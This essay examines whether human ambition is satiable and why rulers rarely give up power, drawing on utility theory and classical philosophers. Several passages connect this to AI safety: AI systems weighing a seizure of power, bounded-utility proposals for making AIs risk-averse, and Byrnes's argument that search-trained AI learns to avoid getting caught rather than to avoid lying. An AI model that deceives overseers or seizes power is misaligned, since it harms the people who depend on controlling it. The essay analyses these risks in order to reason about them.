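# Is human ambition satiable, and why do so few rulers give up power?

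## What it means for an ambition to be satiable

Ambition is the desire for more of something, usually wealth, status or power. People have long argued about whether anyone can satisfy it, and the question matters most for rulers. If the desire for power could be satisfied the way hunger can, one would expect rulers to step down once they had enough, but few do. Some writers still hold that human ambition has natural limits. Others think it grows with success, and others think ambition has little to do with whether rulers leave power, because circumstances decide that.

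The question of whether ambition is satiable has lately become relevant to AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to work on superintelligent AI, hope that enhanced people might one day work out how to make such machines safe. Enhancement means raising a person's intelligence, lifespan or other capacities beyond the normal human range. In a companion essay, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they describe humans as "pre-aligned", though they grant that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. Their own case rests on the social motives that clever people share with everyone else. But trust in enhanced people also draws on the belief that human wants run out, so that an enhanced person, or a mind that engineers had built by copying a human brain, would sooner or later have enough. The term *human-derived mind*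 covers both. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the related claim that people dislike gambling with what they have, and that this is probably a large part of why so few of them ever attempt world conquest.

### Full, flattening, capped

People use "satiable" for at least three different properties, and arguments about ambition go wrong when they slide from one to another.

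A desire is *satiable* in the strict sense when a person can meet it fully, after which more of the thing adds nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of oxygen in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but someone with plenty of air doesn't stockpile canisters. Hunger is satiable too, although it comes back, and a ruler's desire may likewise be satisfied one year and return the next. A desire is *insatiable* when more is always better, however much one has.

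*Diminishing returns* is a much weaker property than satiability. Each further unit adds less than the one before, but every unit may still add something. A second house matters less to its owner than the first, and a tenth hardly matters, yet the owner would still rather have ten than nine. So a desire with diminishing returns can, strictly speaking, be insatiable.

The third property is bounded utility. Economists represent how good an outcome is for an agent by a number, its *utility*, and assume that an agent facing uncertain options picks the one with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. People don't actually do this calculation, but it lets us describe different kinds of desire precisely. Utility is *bounded* when there is a limit it can approach but never exceed. An agent with bounded utility may never be satiated, because its utility can keep rising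 towards the limit without reaching it.

A satiable desire has a ceiling and reaches it. Utility that keeps rising towards a ceiling must eventually flatten, but utility can also flatten without having a ceiling. The ceiling matters more than the flattening when an agent decides what to risk.

### One gamble, four agents

Let w be the amount an agent has of whatever it wants, and let k be a fixed amount that sets the scale. Suppose its utility is

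u(w) = w / (w + k).

An agent's utility has a ceiling of 1. It is 0 for an agent with nothing, 0.5 for one with k, 0.9 for one with 9k, and 0.99 for one with 99k.

Suppose the agent that holds 99k can take a gamble that leaves it with 9,999k, about a hundred times as much, if it wins and nothing if it loses. Winning is worth 0.9999 and losing is worth 0, so with a chance p of winning, the gamble is worth p × 0.9999 on average. Keeping the 99k is worth 0.99, so the agent should accept only if p is above 0.99 / 0.9999, or about 0.9901. A bigger prize would hardly lower this threshold. No prize is worth more than 1, so the agent should refuse any such gamble if its chance of winning is 99% or less, however large the prize.

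By contrast, an agent with u(w) = w values every unit equally. It accepts the bet if p × 9,999k is more than 99k, that is, if p is above roughly 0.0099. It would therefore accept a 1% chance of winning, knowing that it will lose everything about 99 times in 100. This agent is the simplest *open-ended optimiser*, one that keeps using resources to raise a score that has no upper limit.

The logarithm falls between them. Take u(w) = ln(1 + w/k), which has steeply diminishing returns but no ceiling. The utility of 9,999k is ln 10,000, exactly twice the ln 100 the agent gets from 99k, so it would give up a sure 99k for a chance at 9,999k at anything better than even odds. That already makes it far bolder than the bounded agent. Here the size of the prize does matter. If the prize is about 10²⁰ times k, the agent will accept any chance better than 10%, and at about 10²⁰⁰ times k, any chance better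 than 1%. *Risk-Averse AIs* makes the general point that if an agent's utility has no ceiling, some possible prize would make it gamble, however generous the safe alternative and however poor the odds.

| Utility | Kind of wanting | Odds needed to stake 99k on 9,999k | Odds needed as the prize grows without limit | Takes a free and safe gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w/k up to 1, then flat | full at k | certainty | certainty | doesn't care |
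| w / (w + k) | ceiling, never reached | about 99% | 99% | yes |
| ln(1 + w/k) | diminishing returns, no ceiling | 50% | falls towards zero | yes |
| w | every unit counts the same | about 1% | falls towards zero | yes |

The last column shows that without the risk, the bounded agent takes the 9,999k, because 0.9999 is more than 0.99. It still does so at a risk of half a percent. Boundedness limits what an agent will risk to get more, but not how much it will take when taking more is easy and safe. Someone who trusts a person of bounded ambition is therefore trusting that seizing more will stay dangerous or difficult.

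The bounded agent becomes more willing to take a given bet as it gets richer. When it holds only k, it refuses any coin toss in which it could lose that k, whatever the prize, because losing would take its utility from 1/2 to 0 and winning can't take it past 1. When it holds 99k, it will stake k on a coin toss if winning brings slightly more than 1.02k. Its preferences haven't changed, but k is now a small part of its wealth. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that developers train machines towards a different bounded curve, 1 − e^(−αw), with which an agent accepts the same bets at every level of wealth. The paper calls this curve a bad model of human preferences because people do become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer.

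The paper also has an example of how everyday behaviour can hide a person's ceiling. An agent with that curve, and α at one millionth per dollar, is nearly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a coin toss for $2,001. It looks like a plain maximiser of money, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Yet the same agent would rather have a 51% chance of about $3.94 million than a 50% chance of an arbitrarily large fortune. A person's greed or modesty over small sums therefore doesn't settle whether they have a ceiling, even a low one.

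Treating power as a quantity w is a simplification, because power has no natural unit. A province, for example, isn't worth a fixed number of army divisions. The table still separates claims that people ordinarily blur when they talk about "enough".

### Bostrom's satiable and insatiable values

The satiable/insatiable distinction in the recent debate comes from work on AI. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if nobody could make AI systems robustly safe, builders might still lower the danger by giving them demands for resources that were easy to satiate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, cites Shulman and applies the idea to people. He describes parts of human values as "highly resource-satiable", meaning that a modest amount of resources would go most of the way to fulfilling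 them. If that is right, and a very powerful AI has resources on an astronomical scale, then whether the AI gives human values some weight matters more than whether it cares about nothing else.

Bostrom's example of a value that is not resource-satiable is hedonistic utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On that theory, one more happy mind adds the same value whether ten others exist or ten billion, so its utility function is the straight line in the last row of the table. The utilitarian isn't selfish, which shows that an insatiable ambition needn't be greedy. A person who wants power in order to help everybody may have less reason to stop than a person who wants a palace. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a single limitless want is enough to make a whole set of wants insatiable, even if all the others can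 be satisfied.

Later work uses the label more loosely. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy so large that 5% of it would give every human being $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare, which they estimate would require a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. They write that a small fraction of such wealth could "nearly max out" many values whose returns in resources diminish "over reasonable expenditure brackets", and they call these values resource-satiable. The term now covers desires that can be fully satisfied, desires with a ceiling, and desires whose returns merely diminish over the range anyone has looked at. These distinctions hardly matter for deciding how to share out a very rich world, but they matter for guessing what someone would do with a chance at everything, where they account for the difference between 99%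 and 50% in the table.

They also claim that typical individuals have "fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in power". Their evidence is that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so the preference does show an aversion to risk. But control of one's own life is hardly the same good as control of nine other people's. The example shows that people badly want not to be at someone else's mercy. It doesn't show whether someone who already has that security, and also rules ten people, would like to rule ten thousand, which is the question that matters for rulers.

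Wealth and power also differ in that growth can give everybody more goods but can't give everybody a higher rank. Rank is a *positional good*, something whose value depends on having more of it than other people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that pleasure drawn from relative status or from power over others is "structurally scarce". So even if most human wants turned out to be easy to satisfy, the desire to rank above other people could remain unsatisfied in a world of any size.

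### Power for itself and power for something else

A person may want power for its own sake, for the pleasure of commanding, or *instrumentally*, as a means to something else, such as safety, money, or a reform.

Whether an instrumental desire is satiable depends on what it serves. A ruler who wants power to finish one project has a satiable desire for it, because the power has no further use once the project is complete. A ruler who wants power to make the world better has a project without an end. Power sought for safety is harder to classify. Suppose a ruler wants only to survive, and that a ruler with strength w facing rivals of combined strength k survives with probability w/(w + k). This is the bounded curve again, and the wish to survive is modest. At w = 99k, the ruler is 99% safe. If the rivals then become ten times as strong, the ruler's chance of survival drops to about 91%, and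 getting back to 99% takes ten times the old strength. An observer might conclude that having power had made the ruler want more of it, even though the ruler's desire to survive had not changed.

The scale can also change from within the person, through *aspiration adaptation*, the tendency for a person's sense of "enough" to rise with what the person already has. In the formula, k rises with w, so the ceiling stays as far away as ever. A frightened ruler and a ruler with rising aspirations can look alike from outside, but better guarantees of safety might calm the frightened one and would not help the other.

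### Five ways of leaving office

Nobody can observe a ruler's utility function, so much of the evidence about political ambition has to come from departures from office. Some departures are much better evidence than others. Leaving aside deaths in office, it helps to sort them into five kinds.

A departure is *forced* when a coup, an uprising or an invading army removes the ruler, or when the ruler resigns minutes ahead of one. A forced departure is not evidence of whether the ruler's ambition was satisfied.

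A departure is *required by rule* when a ruler obeys the law and leaves after a term ends or an election is lost. How much this reveals about the ruler's ambition depends largely on how hard the law would have been to evade. Only some presidents are in a position to attempt *term-limit evasion*, the use of legal or political devices to stay in power past a constitutional limit. A president who steps down on schedule because the courts and the army would allow nothing else has shown respect for force, and perhaps for law, but has not shown that their ambition was satisfied.

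A *negotiated* departure is one in which the ruler gets something in return, such as immunity from prosecution, a pension or a safe place of exile. The gamble helps show when such bargains work. Suppose a palace is worth 99k to a ruler and a comfortable villa abroad 9k, and the ruler would lose everything if overthrown in the palace or betrayed in the villa. With the bounded curve, the palace is worth 0.99 and the villa 0.9. If the ruler has an 80% chance of holding on to the palace, the villa is the better choice when the promise of safety there is more than 88% reliable. For a ruler who values things in a straight line, the palace is worth eleven times as much as the villa, and even a perfectly reliable promise fails unless the chance of holding on is below about 9%. So limited ambition makes a ruler much easier to persuade to leave, provided that the ruler believes the offer. *Risk-Averse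 AIs* gives a similar condition for deals with machines, which work roughly when the machine thinks it is more likely to receive payment for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. Where no one can make a believable promise, a ruler may face an *exit dilemma*, in which leaving office is more dangerous than staying, and may then cling to power without enjoying it.

In a *nominal exit*, the ruler gives up the office but keeps much of its power, perhaps through a loyal successor or continued control of the army or the ruling party. If we count departures by who holds the title, we will wrongly count these exits as surrenders of power.

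The remaining category is *voluntary relinquishment*, giving up power that one could probably have kept. These are the only cases in which the departure itself is good evidence of what the ruler wanted, and even then the reason may be exhaustion, illness, a finished project or a preference for some other kind of glory. The definition is also hard to apply, because a historian has to judge what would have happened if the ruler had tried to stay, and the best examples are rulers who never tried.

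## The view that human ambition has natural limits

Most people who have what they need don't spend their days trying to rule their neighbours. Those who think ambition has natural limits see this as normal and conquerors as exceptions. They have three main arguments, each of which could hold even if the others failed. Human needs are finite, so beyond some point more possessions and power are of no use. Life is short, so anyone who wants to enjoy what they have must at some point stop acquiring more. And people want esteem, which they can sometimes win by giving power up.

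### Needs are finite

The oldest version of this view is about household property. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle treats possessions as tools. No craft needs an unlimited number of tools, and a carpenter with a thousand hammers builds no better than one with three. Aristotle defines true wealth as the stock of tools that a household or a city uses to live well, so people need only a limited amount of it. He was contradicting the Athenian lawgiver and poet Solon, who had written that riches have no fixed limit.

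Aristotle thinks people pile up money because they confuse a means with an end. A doctor pursues health without limit, but uses only as much medicine as health requires. Wealth, like medicine, is a means. Someone who trades shoes for food stops after getting enough food, but someone who trades shoes for money, and wants the money for its own sake, has no reason to stop at any particular sum. Aristotle uses Midas as a warning, the king in the fable whose food turned to gold, leaving him nothing to eat.

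In the language of utility, Aristotle's householder is satiated at a level of wealth k, while his money-maker values every additional coin equally. But Aristotle's claim is about how much people have reason to want. He thought they have to learn this limit, because their desires don't stop there by themselves. He says that in practice everyone who makes money keeps accumulating it, and he blames this on caring about living but not about living well. Elsewhere in the *Politics*, he gives an early description of aspiration adaptation. People are satisfied at first with a payment of two obols, a small sum, but once they are used to it they want more, and then more again.

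Epicurus, who taught in Athens a generation later, made a stronger claim. He held that the goal of life is pleasure, by which he meant freedom from bodily pain and fear. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he says that plain food gives as much pleasure as a costly meal once the pain of hunger has gone. A richer diet only varies the pleasure, so hunger is satiable in the strict sense. He separates natural desires, some of which are necessary for life, comfort or happiness, from groundless ones. He applies this distinction to money in a maxim from *The Doctrines and Sayings of Epicurus*, a collection on the NewEpicurean website. The wealth nature requires is limited and easy to get, while the wealth people idly imagine they need "stretches on to infinity".

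According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus*, Epicurus regarded the desires for power, wealth and fame as groundless, or empty. They have no natural limit, because a person can always get more and wants more after getting it. But his explanation of why people chase power supports the natural-limits view. He thought they wrongly believe it will protect them from other people. Safety is a natural need, and a person can have enough of it. In one maxim he says that people who sought fame for the sake of safety satisfied a natural need if they ended up safe, and otherwise failed to get what they had wanted from the start. He advised living quietly, away from public life.

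On this view, endless ambition is a mistaken way of pursuing something finite, and a person who saw the mistake would stop. A defender of natural limits can add that wiser people are more likely to see it, so making people wiser might curb their ambition. But a ruler in an exit dilemma can't safely retire, and may be right to believe that only more power will keep them alive.

### Life is short

The argument from mortality works even for someone who always wants more. Suppose a merchant has T years left, earns at a steady rate for s of them, and spends the remaining T − s years enjoying the fortune. For simplicity, let the enjoyment not use the fortune up. If each year's enjoyment is proportional to the size of the fortune, the total is proportional to

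s(T − s),

which is greatest when s = T/2. A merchant with 30 years left should stop earning after 15. If the returns diminish, so that each year's enjoyment goes up only with the square root of the fortune, the total is proportional to (T − s)√s, and the best time to stop is T/3, or after 10 years. Even the merchant who values every coin equally should stop well before the end, because a merchant who never stops never enjoys any of it.

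Death also means that every fortune and office will pass to someone else. The holder can influence only when this happens and who gets it. A founder who hands over early can train the heir, correct the first mistakes and live to see what they built survive. This is a good reason for anyone who cares what happens to their work to hand it over early.

The calculation assumes that acquiring and enjoying are separate, and I doubt that this is true of power. The merchant has to leave the shop to enjoy the money. A ruler who enjoys commanding people can do so every day in office, even while gaining more people to command, and so never has to stop acquiring to start enjoying. A ruler who cares about a dynasty or a cause may also be planning for centuries they won't see. The limit also depends on lifespan, so a merchant with 300 years left should go on earning for 150.

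Longer lives wouldn't weaken Epicurus's version of the argument from mortality. He thought that unlimited time holds no more pleasure than limited time, because a person whose needs are met already has all the pleasure there is. He also wrote, in the Letter to Menoeceus, that people lose the yearning for immortality once they understand that death is nothing to them, because the dead feel nothing. But his point about time assumes that needs are finite, so it can't rescue the argument if the need for power is unlimited.

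### Some esteem comes from giving power up

Adam Smith, the Scottish economist and philosopher, argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people naturally want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning that they want to deserve love and praise as well as receive them. He thought sensible people get little pleasure from applause for something they didn't do, but some pleasure from a good act that nobody noticed. They judge themselves through the eyes of an imagined fair-minded observer, whom Smith called the impartial spectator.

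If Smith is right, ordering a crowd to cheer won't satisfy a tyrant, because the order can't make the tyrant deserve it. Giving up power can earn deserved praise, because everybody can see the sacrifice. The usual example is George Washington, who gave up command of the army and later the presidency.

This argument requires only that leaving office is sometimes more admired than staying, so that even a ruler with an insatiable desire for admiration would step down. It doesn't require the desire for esteem to have a limit, since esteem is partly a positional good and some people can never get enough of it.

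Smith himself saw that the same desire can keep people in office. In an earlier chapter he says that for people used to public admiration, all other pleasures "sicken and decay". He asks how many fallen statesmen have got over their ambition, and clearly thinks very few have.

In *Federalist* 72 (1788), one of a series of essays urging New York to ratify the United States Constitution, Alexander Hamilton called the love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds". He was arguing against presidential term limits. He thought that a president who loved fame would start great public works only if there was a chance of staying to finish them. He added that an ambitious president who had to leave for good would be more tempted to seize power than one who could hope to keep it by governing well. He also disliked the thought of several former presidents wandering about the country like "discontented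 ghosts". His remark supports the idea that esteem restrains rulers only in part, because he expected the love of fame to make presidents serve the public while in office but not to make them leave.

So the esteem argument needs two more things: an audience that admires leaving, and a ruler who cares what that audience thinks.

### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Smith described the wish to deserve praise but did not explain how a brain could produce it. In *Social drives 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) proposes a mechanism, which he calls Approval Reward.

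Byrnes starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to repeat whatever led to a reward signal. Byrnes argues that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem send these signals. Pain triggers a negative signal, eating when hungry triggers a positive one, and there are probably dozens of other innate drives. When a positive signal comes right after a thought, whatever the thought was about starts to seem good in itself and becomes a desire.

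One of the proposed circuits responds to other people's feelings. Suppose Alice is with a friend or someone she admires, who is paying attention to her. The circuit sends a positive signal if that person seems pleased with her and a negative one if they seem displeased. These signals are called Approval Reward. If Alice sees the other person as an enemy, the signs flip, and she may enjoy annoying them.

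Alice can set off the signal just by thinking. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains this with spiders. Genes can build a circuit that detects a big spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. If the brain punished only the sight, Alice could stop the punishment by closing her eyes. So the brain must generalise from spiders she sees to spiders she believes are there, and send a real signal for both. Approval generalises in the same way, so Alice gets a small reward when she merely imagines her friends seeing what she is doing. Byrnes calls the result pride, and guesses that an ordinary person may get this reward 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

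That could stop people from being ruthless because their reward depends partly on their own thoughts about themselves, which they can't hide from their own brains. Alice feels bad about cheating a friend as soon as she pictures it, even if she is sure that nobody will find out. By contrast, Byrnes (2025) argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* that if an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed a rule, the robot would come to want the engineer to notice it following the rule, rather than to value the rule itself, and would learn to deceive.

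Approval Reward also affects which long plans people carry out. Byrnes thinks that someone who saves for three months to buy a car is usually rewarded by pride while saving, not just by the car at the end. A plan that would shame them in front of everyone they admire brings no such reward. For most people, betraying their colleagues to seize power is such a plan, and they drop the idea long before they calculate its odds. Byrnes estimates that something like 99% of people follow norms for their own sake, and thinks that institutions depend on this far more than on checks and balances.

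Ambitions can also change with age. An agent that cares only about some future outcome has a reason to protect its goal from change, since the outcome is less likely if it stops wanting it. People usually don't protect their goals this way. Byrnes notes that they think it normal and good for their values to change over the years, as long as their friends and idols would respect the change. Someone who wanted to run the country at 35 and would rather grow roses at 70 rarely feels that they have failed.

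Alice's imagined audience resembles Smith's impartial spectator, but it consists of the people she happens to admire, so it isn't impartial. Byrnes says the norms she picks up from them could be honesty or ruthlessness. If she admires conquerors, she will feel proud of conquering. The account is still a hypothesis. Byrnes says nobody has found the groups of neurons that would mark other people as friends or enemies, and the support for the account so far is that it makes sense of a lot of familiar behaviour.

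Byrnes studies Approval Reward because future AIs may have nothing like it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that AI systems become capable in one of two ways. Some search for whatever actions achieve a goal, and these are ruthless by default. If they are taught that "it's bad to lie", they learn that "it's bad to get caught lying". Others imitate people, as today's language models largely do, and pick up some of their decency. Byrnes expects that taking any system far beyond human knowledge will require searching for actions that work, and that the system will be ruthless unless programmers deliberately build in something like human social instincts. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and Byrnes has strong doubts about whether Approval Reward would work in a machine. One reader objected that a model that starts by imitating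 people might keep human-like goals through later training. Byrnes replied that the effect of its early training would wear off if the model went on learning by itself for long enough.

### From human limits to trust in human-derived minds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists four factors that decide whether an AI with a chance to seize power will take it: how content it is with its best peaceful option, how averse it is to the means of seizing power, how much it fears the results of failing, and how much it wants the power. The same factors apply to people. If needs are finite, a comfortable person is already content. If life is short, power is worth less to someone who will soon lose it. If people want to deserve esteem, most will find the means of seizing power repellent.

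On this view, a mind derived from a human is more likely than an artificial optimiser to pass up a chance to take over the world. Ordinary people have these limits, an enhanced person would start out with them, and an accurate copy of a human brain would include the circuits that produce them. An artificial optimiser would have them only if somebody managed to build them in. This doesn't make human-derived minds safe. Byrnes expects artificial superintelligence to be far scarier than any human, but agrees that humans with power are scary too. Carlsmith doubts that a mind needs human-like motives to be safe, because a machine with strange motives could be safe if it reliably rejected every option for seizing power. However, Carlsmith thinks it extremely dangerous to rely on that in machines smarter than people.

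Two of the premises carry most of the weight, and neither follows from the arguments above.

One assumption of this view is that the limits hold for power as well as for comfort. The philosophers who first argued for limits give this little support. Epicurus thought the desire for power had no natural limit. Aristotle observed that men don't become tyrants to keep out the cold, and that the greatest crimes come from excess, not need. Thakkar (2025) argues in *Aristotle on Moneymaking* that Aristotle never extended his critique of money-making to the rest of his political theory, because he thought of a political community as an arrangement of offices. Surveys of how much money people want can test the limit on comfort, but they provide little evidence about the desire for power. Byrnes separates the wish for admiration from the wish to dominate. *Social status part 2/2* describes an innate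 "drive to feel feared", which is much stronger in some people than in others and which Approval Reward does not explain.

The other premise is that what holds for typical people also holds for the unusual people who get near great power. Byrnes thinks sociopaths feel little or no Approval Reward. Suppose they are 1% of the population and, to use an invented figure, 20 times as likely as anyone else to seek and gain high office. They would then hold about 17% of high offices, since 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 and 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.99) is roughly 0.17. An average over the whole population would barely reflect them.

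Power may also weaken these limits in people who began with normal ones. Approval Reward depends on whose approval a person cares about, and powerful people can choose their company. Byrnes expects them to surround themselves with flatterers because it feels nice, and expects the flattery to increase because people care most about pleasing someone important. A ruler can also come to see critics as enemies, whose disapproval no longer hurts. One reader of Byrnes's posts claimed to have done something similar on purpose, by replacing the imagined audience with an invented character, and to have felt proud of selfish acts afterwards. That is a single anecdote, but a ruler with a court and a censor would find it much easier to change whose approval matters to him.

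The first enhanced people probably wouldn't be typical either. They would be volunteers for a risky procedure or people a government or company had picked, and both routes favour the ambitious.

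## The view that ambition grows with success

Those who hold that ambition grows with success expect the most successful people to be the most restless, and they explain this in two ways. One explanation is that power is enjoyable, and having some makes a person want more. The other is that a person can't keep power safe without getting more. Both explanations predict many of the same wars, but if the danger went away, a ruler who expands out of fear would stop, while one who expands out of appetite would find it easier to carry on.

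### Appetite

Plato described the appetite for power in the ninth book of *The Republic*, written around 375 BC. He thinks everyone has lawless desires that come out in dreams, and that in some people law and reason keep them down. The future tyrant is a young man whose companions encourage every desire until one passion controls the rest. He develops new wants day and night, and when his income can't cover them he borrows, then takes his parents' property, then robs houses and temples. Plato calls his soul "always poor and insatiable", and thinks that if the tyrant comes to rule a city, holding power makes him more jealous, unjust and friendless.

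Plato also explains why feeding these desires doesn't quiet them. He says most strong bodily pleasures are only relief from pain. Someone who has just stopped being hungry mistakes that relief for the height of pleasure, like a climber who has got from the bottom to the middle and thinks it is the top because he has never seen the summit. The pursuit of honour and victory is just as unsatisfying when reason doesn't guide it. So the tyrant wants more and more without enjoying himself more, and Plato thinks him the most miserable of men.

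Like Epicurus, Plato thinks endless desire is a disorder that wisdom cures. But he gives a reason to doubt that rulers will be cured, since a tyrant is the one person in the city whom the law no longer restrains. His portrait of the tyrant is weak evidence because he was trying to prove that the just life is the happiest. He even calculates that a good king lives 729 times more pleasantly than a tyrant.

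Plutarch's *Life of Pyrrhus* describes a conversation between Pyrrhus, the king of Epirus in north-western Greece, and his adviser Cineas. Pyrrhus was preparing to invade Italy around 280 BC when Cineas asked what they would do after beating the Romans. Pyrrhus said they would take the rest of Italy, then Sicily, which was close and easy to capture, and then Carthage and Libya, which no one could resist once they were within reach. Cineas agreed that with so much power they could surely recover Macedonia and rule Greece as well, and asked what they would do then. Pyrrhus said they would relax, drink every day and enjoy each other's conversation. Cineas asked what was stopping them from doing that now. According to Plutarch, the argument left Pyrrhus "more troubled than he was converted". He could see the happiness he was leaving behind but couldn't give up his hopes.

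Plutarch wrote nearly four centuries later, and the conversation between Pyrrhus and Cineas is too neat to be a transcript, but it fits what Pyrrhus did next. He went to Sicily partly because it seemed close to Libya. When the Carthaginians offered him money and ships for peace, he refused unless they left the island altogether, and Plutarch says his good fortune then encouraged him to aim for Libya. Epicurus would say that Pyrrhus wanted a quiet drink with his friends and was mistaken about how to get it. But in the story Cineas points out this mistake to him, and Pyrrhus doesn't change his plans.

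Pyrrhus's plan also causes trouble for the argument that life is short. The merchant with 30 years left, who should stop earning after 15, was earning at a steady rate. Pyrrhus expected each conquest to make the next one easier. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes borrows a joke about this from Lewis Carroll. A professor owes a tailor money and offers to double the bill if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor always waits, so the professor never pays. Suppose that a merchant's fortune doubles every year and that each year's enjoyment is again proportional to its size. The total enjoyment from stopping after s years is then proportional to

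2ˢ(T − s),

which is greatest when T − s = 1/ln 2, so the best time to stop is about 1.4 years before the end. Even if the fortune grows by only 10% a year, the merchant with 30 years left should go on for more than 19. The people whose gains compound have the best reason to put off enjoying them, and they are also the most successful.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argues in *Power* (1938) that people who have met their needs find something else to pursue, whereas a boa constrictor that has eaten sleeps until it is hungry again. His example is Xerxes, the Persian king, who had plenty of food, clothes and wives when he invaded Greece. In the opening chapter, "The Impulse to Power", Russell says that only imagination limits how far people want to expand. He thinks those with a little power or glory are wrong to believe that slightly more would satisfy them.

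In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (1950), Russell names four desires that have no limit: acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and the love of power. He thinks vanity and the love of power grow stronger as they are satisfied. The more people read about themselves in the newspapers, the more they resent a paper that leaves them out. He also says that using power makes people love it more, whether they are despots or petty officials. His evidence is that before 1914, rich ladies with many servants enjoyed ordering them about more as they grew older. This is his impression of his own social world, and perhaps the change came from aging rather than from having power.

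Russell thinks most people enjoy some kind of power, but that the love of power in its absolute form is rare and is often held back by a liking for ease, pleasure or approval. People also want power only over things they believe they can handle, so someone who enjoys running a household may shrink from running a country. This suggests, though Russell doesn't spell it out, that success can also increase ambition by persuading people that they are competent. A mayor who once thought national office absurd may want it after three good terms, without loving power any more than before.

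Russell also thinks that where high offices are open to everybody, the people who want them most tend to get them. So if rulers want more power than their subjects do, power may have made them more ambitious, or they may have been that way when they started. To find out which, we would have to compare the same people before and after they gained power.

### Security

In *Leviathan* (chapter 11), published in 1651 after a decade of civil war, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes says that everyone has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. This resembles Russell's view, but Hobbes says the cause isn't always a hope of greater pleasure or an inability to be content with moderate power. People can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they get more, which is why even the greatest kings go on making laws at home and wars abroad.

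Two chapters later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that no amount of strength makes anyone safe, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. He adds that some people conquer for pleasure, beyond what their safety requires. Others would gladly live within modest bounds but must also expand to survive. A few people who want conquest can therefore make everyone else act as if they wanted it too.

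Hobbes's argument works even if no ruler wants power for its own sake. Suppose two rulers have strengths a and b, and their chances of surviving each other are a/(a + b) and b/(a + b). Safety is then a positional good, because the two chances add up to 1 and one ruler can become safer only if the other becomes less safe. If each would be content with a 90% chance, each needs nine times the other's strength. They can't both have that, so at any moment at least one of them has a reason to arm.

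The formula applies only where one ruler's survival means the other's fall, and people can change that situation. In Plato's example, a rich man who owns fifty slaves sleeps soundly in a city because every other citizen would defend him. If a god carried him off to a wilderness with his family and his slaves, he would be terrified, and would soon be flattering the slaves and promising them freedom. Plato uses the example to show how a tyrant lives. It also supports Hobbes, because the man's desires are the same in both places and the only difference is whether anyone protects him.

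In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to machines. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to have one car painted red. It could still use more and more energy to check that the car was red and to defend it against anyone painting it blue. A ruler who wants only to keep a throne has the same problem, since there is always something more to guard against. But each further gain in certainty is worth less than the last, so the ruler has reason to keep adding precautions indefinitely only if they continue to require little effort or sacrifice.

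Russell doubted that fear explains the great conquerors. He thought they had unusually deep self-confidence, and he suspected that Attila's mother had spoiled him. But he did think hoarding came partly from fear. Two Estonian girls who had nearly starved in a famine came to live with his family, and although they had plenty to eat, they spent their free time stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. If fear can outlast the danger that caused it, a frightened ruler may go on acquiring power after it has stopped being necessary, even if he is given guarantees of safety.

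Hobbes didn't think a secure king would be content either. He says that once kings feel safe, they develop a new desire, some for fame from new conquests, some for ease and pleasure, and some for admiration of their skill in an art. Only the desire for conquest leads to more war, and a king who mainly wanted ease or admiration for his art might prefer to retire. Hobbes doesn't say how common each kind is.

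### Rank and the limits of esteem

In his essay, written during a depression, Keynes argued that people could solve the problem of scarcity within a century. He predicted that the standard of living in advancing countries would be four to eight times higher by 2030. People could then meet their absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have, so well that they would prefer to spend their energies on other things. But he thought that relative needs, which people satisfy only by feeling superior to others, "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise along with everyone's standard of living.

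If a hundred people all want to be in the top ten, ninety of them will fail, whether the hundred are peasants or billionaires. One person's desire for rank can still be satiable, since someone who wants to be first and gets there has no higher rank to seek. But that person may have ninety-nine rivals, and so faces the problem Hobbes described.

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Tyssedal (2025) argues in *What is a positional good?* that Hirsch meant something wider than rank. On this reading, the term covers any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as old master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. Hirsch thought that people enjoy sharing leadership less than holding it alone, so adding a second leader doesn't double the supply. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he concludes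 that economic growth can't satisfy the desire for leadership positions, however long growth lasts. Competing for them can also be wasteful, because as more people want the same few jobs, they spend more years in education to get what their parents got with less. The Harvard Crimson's review of the book, *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), recalls Hirsch's comparison with a crowd at a show, where one person stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone else has to.

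Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that neither the number of companies nor the number of good jobs in each is fixed. Nor is the number of choirs, churches and football clubs, all of which need leaders. This is a good answer for people who are happy to lead something, but not for someone who wants to lead the largest thing there is. New countries also appear much less often than new companies.

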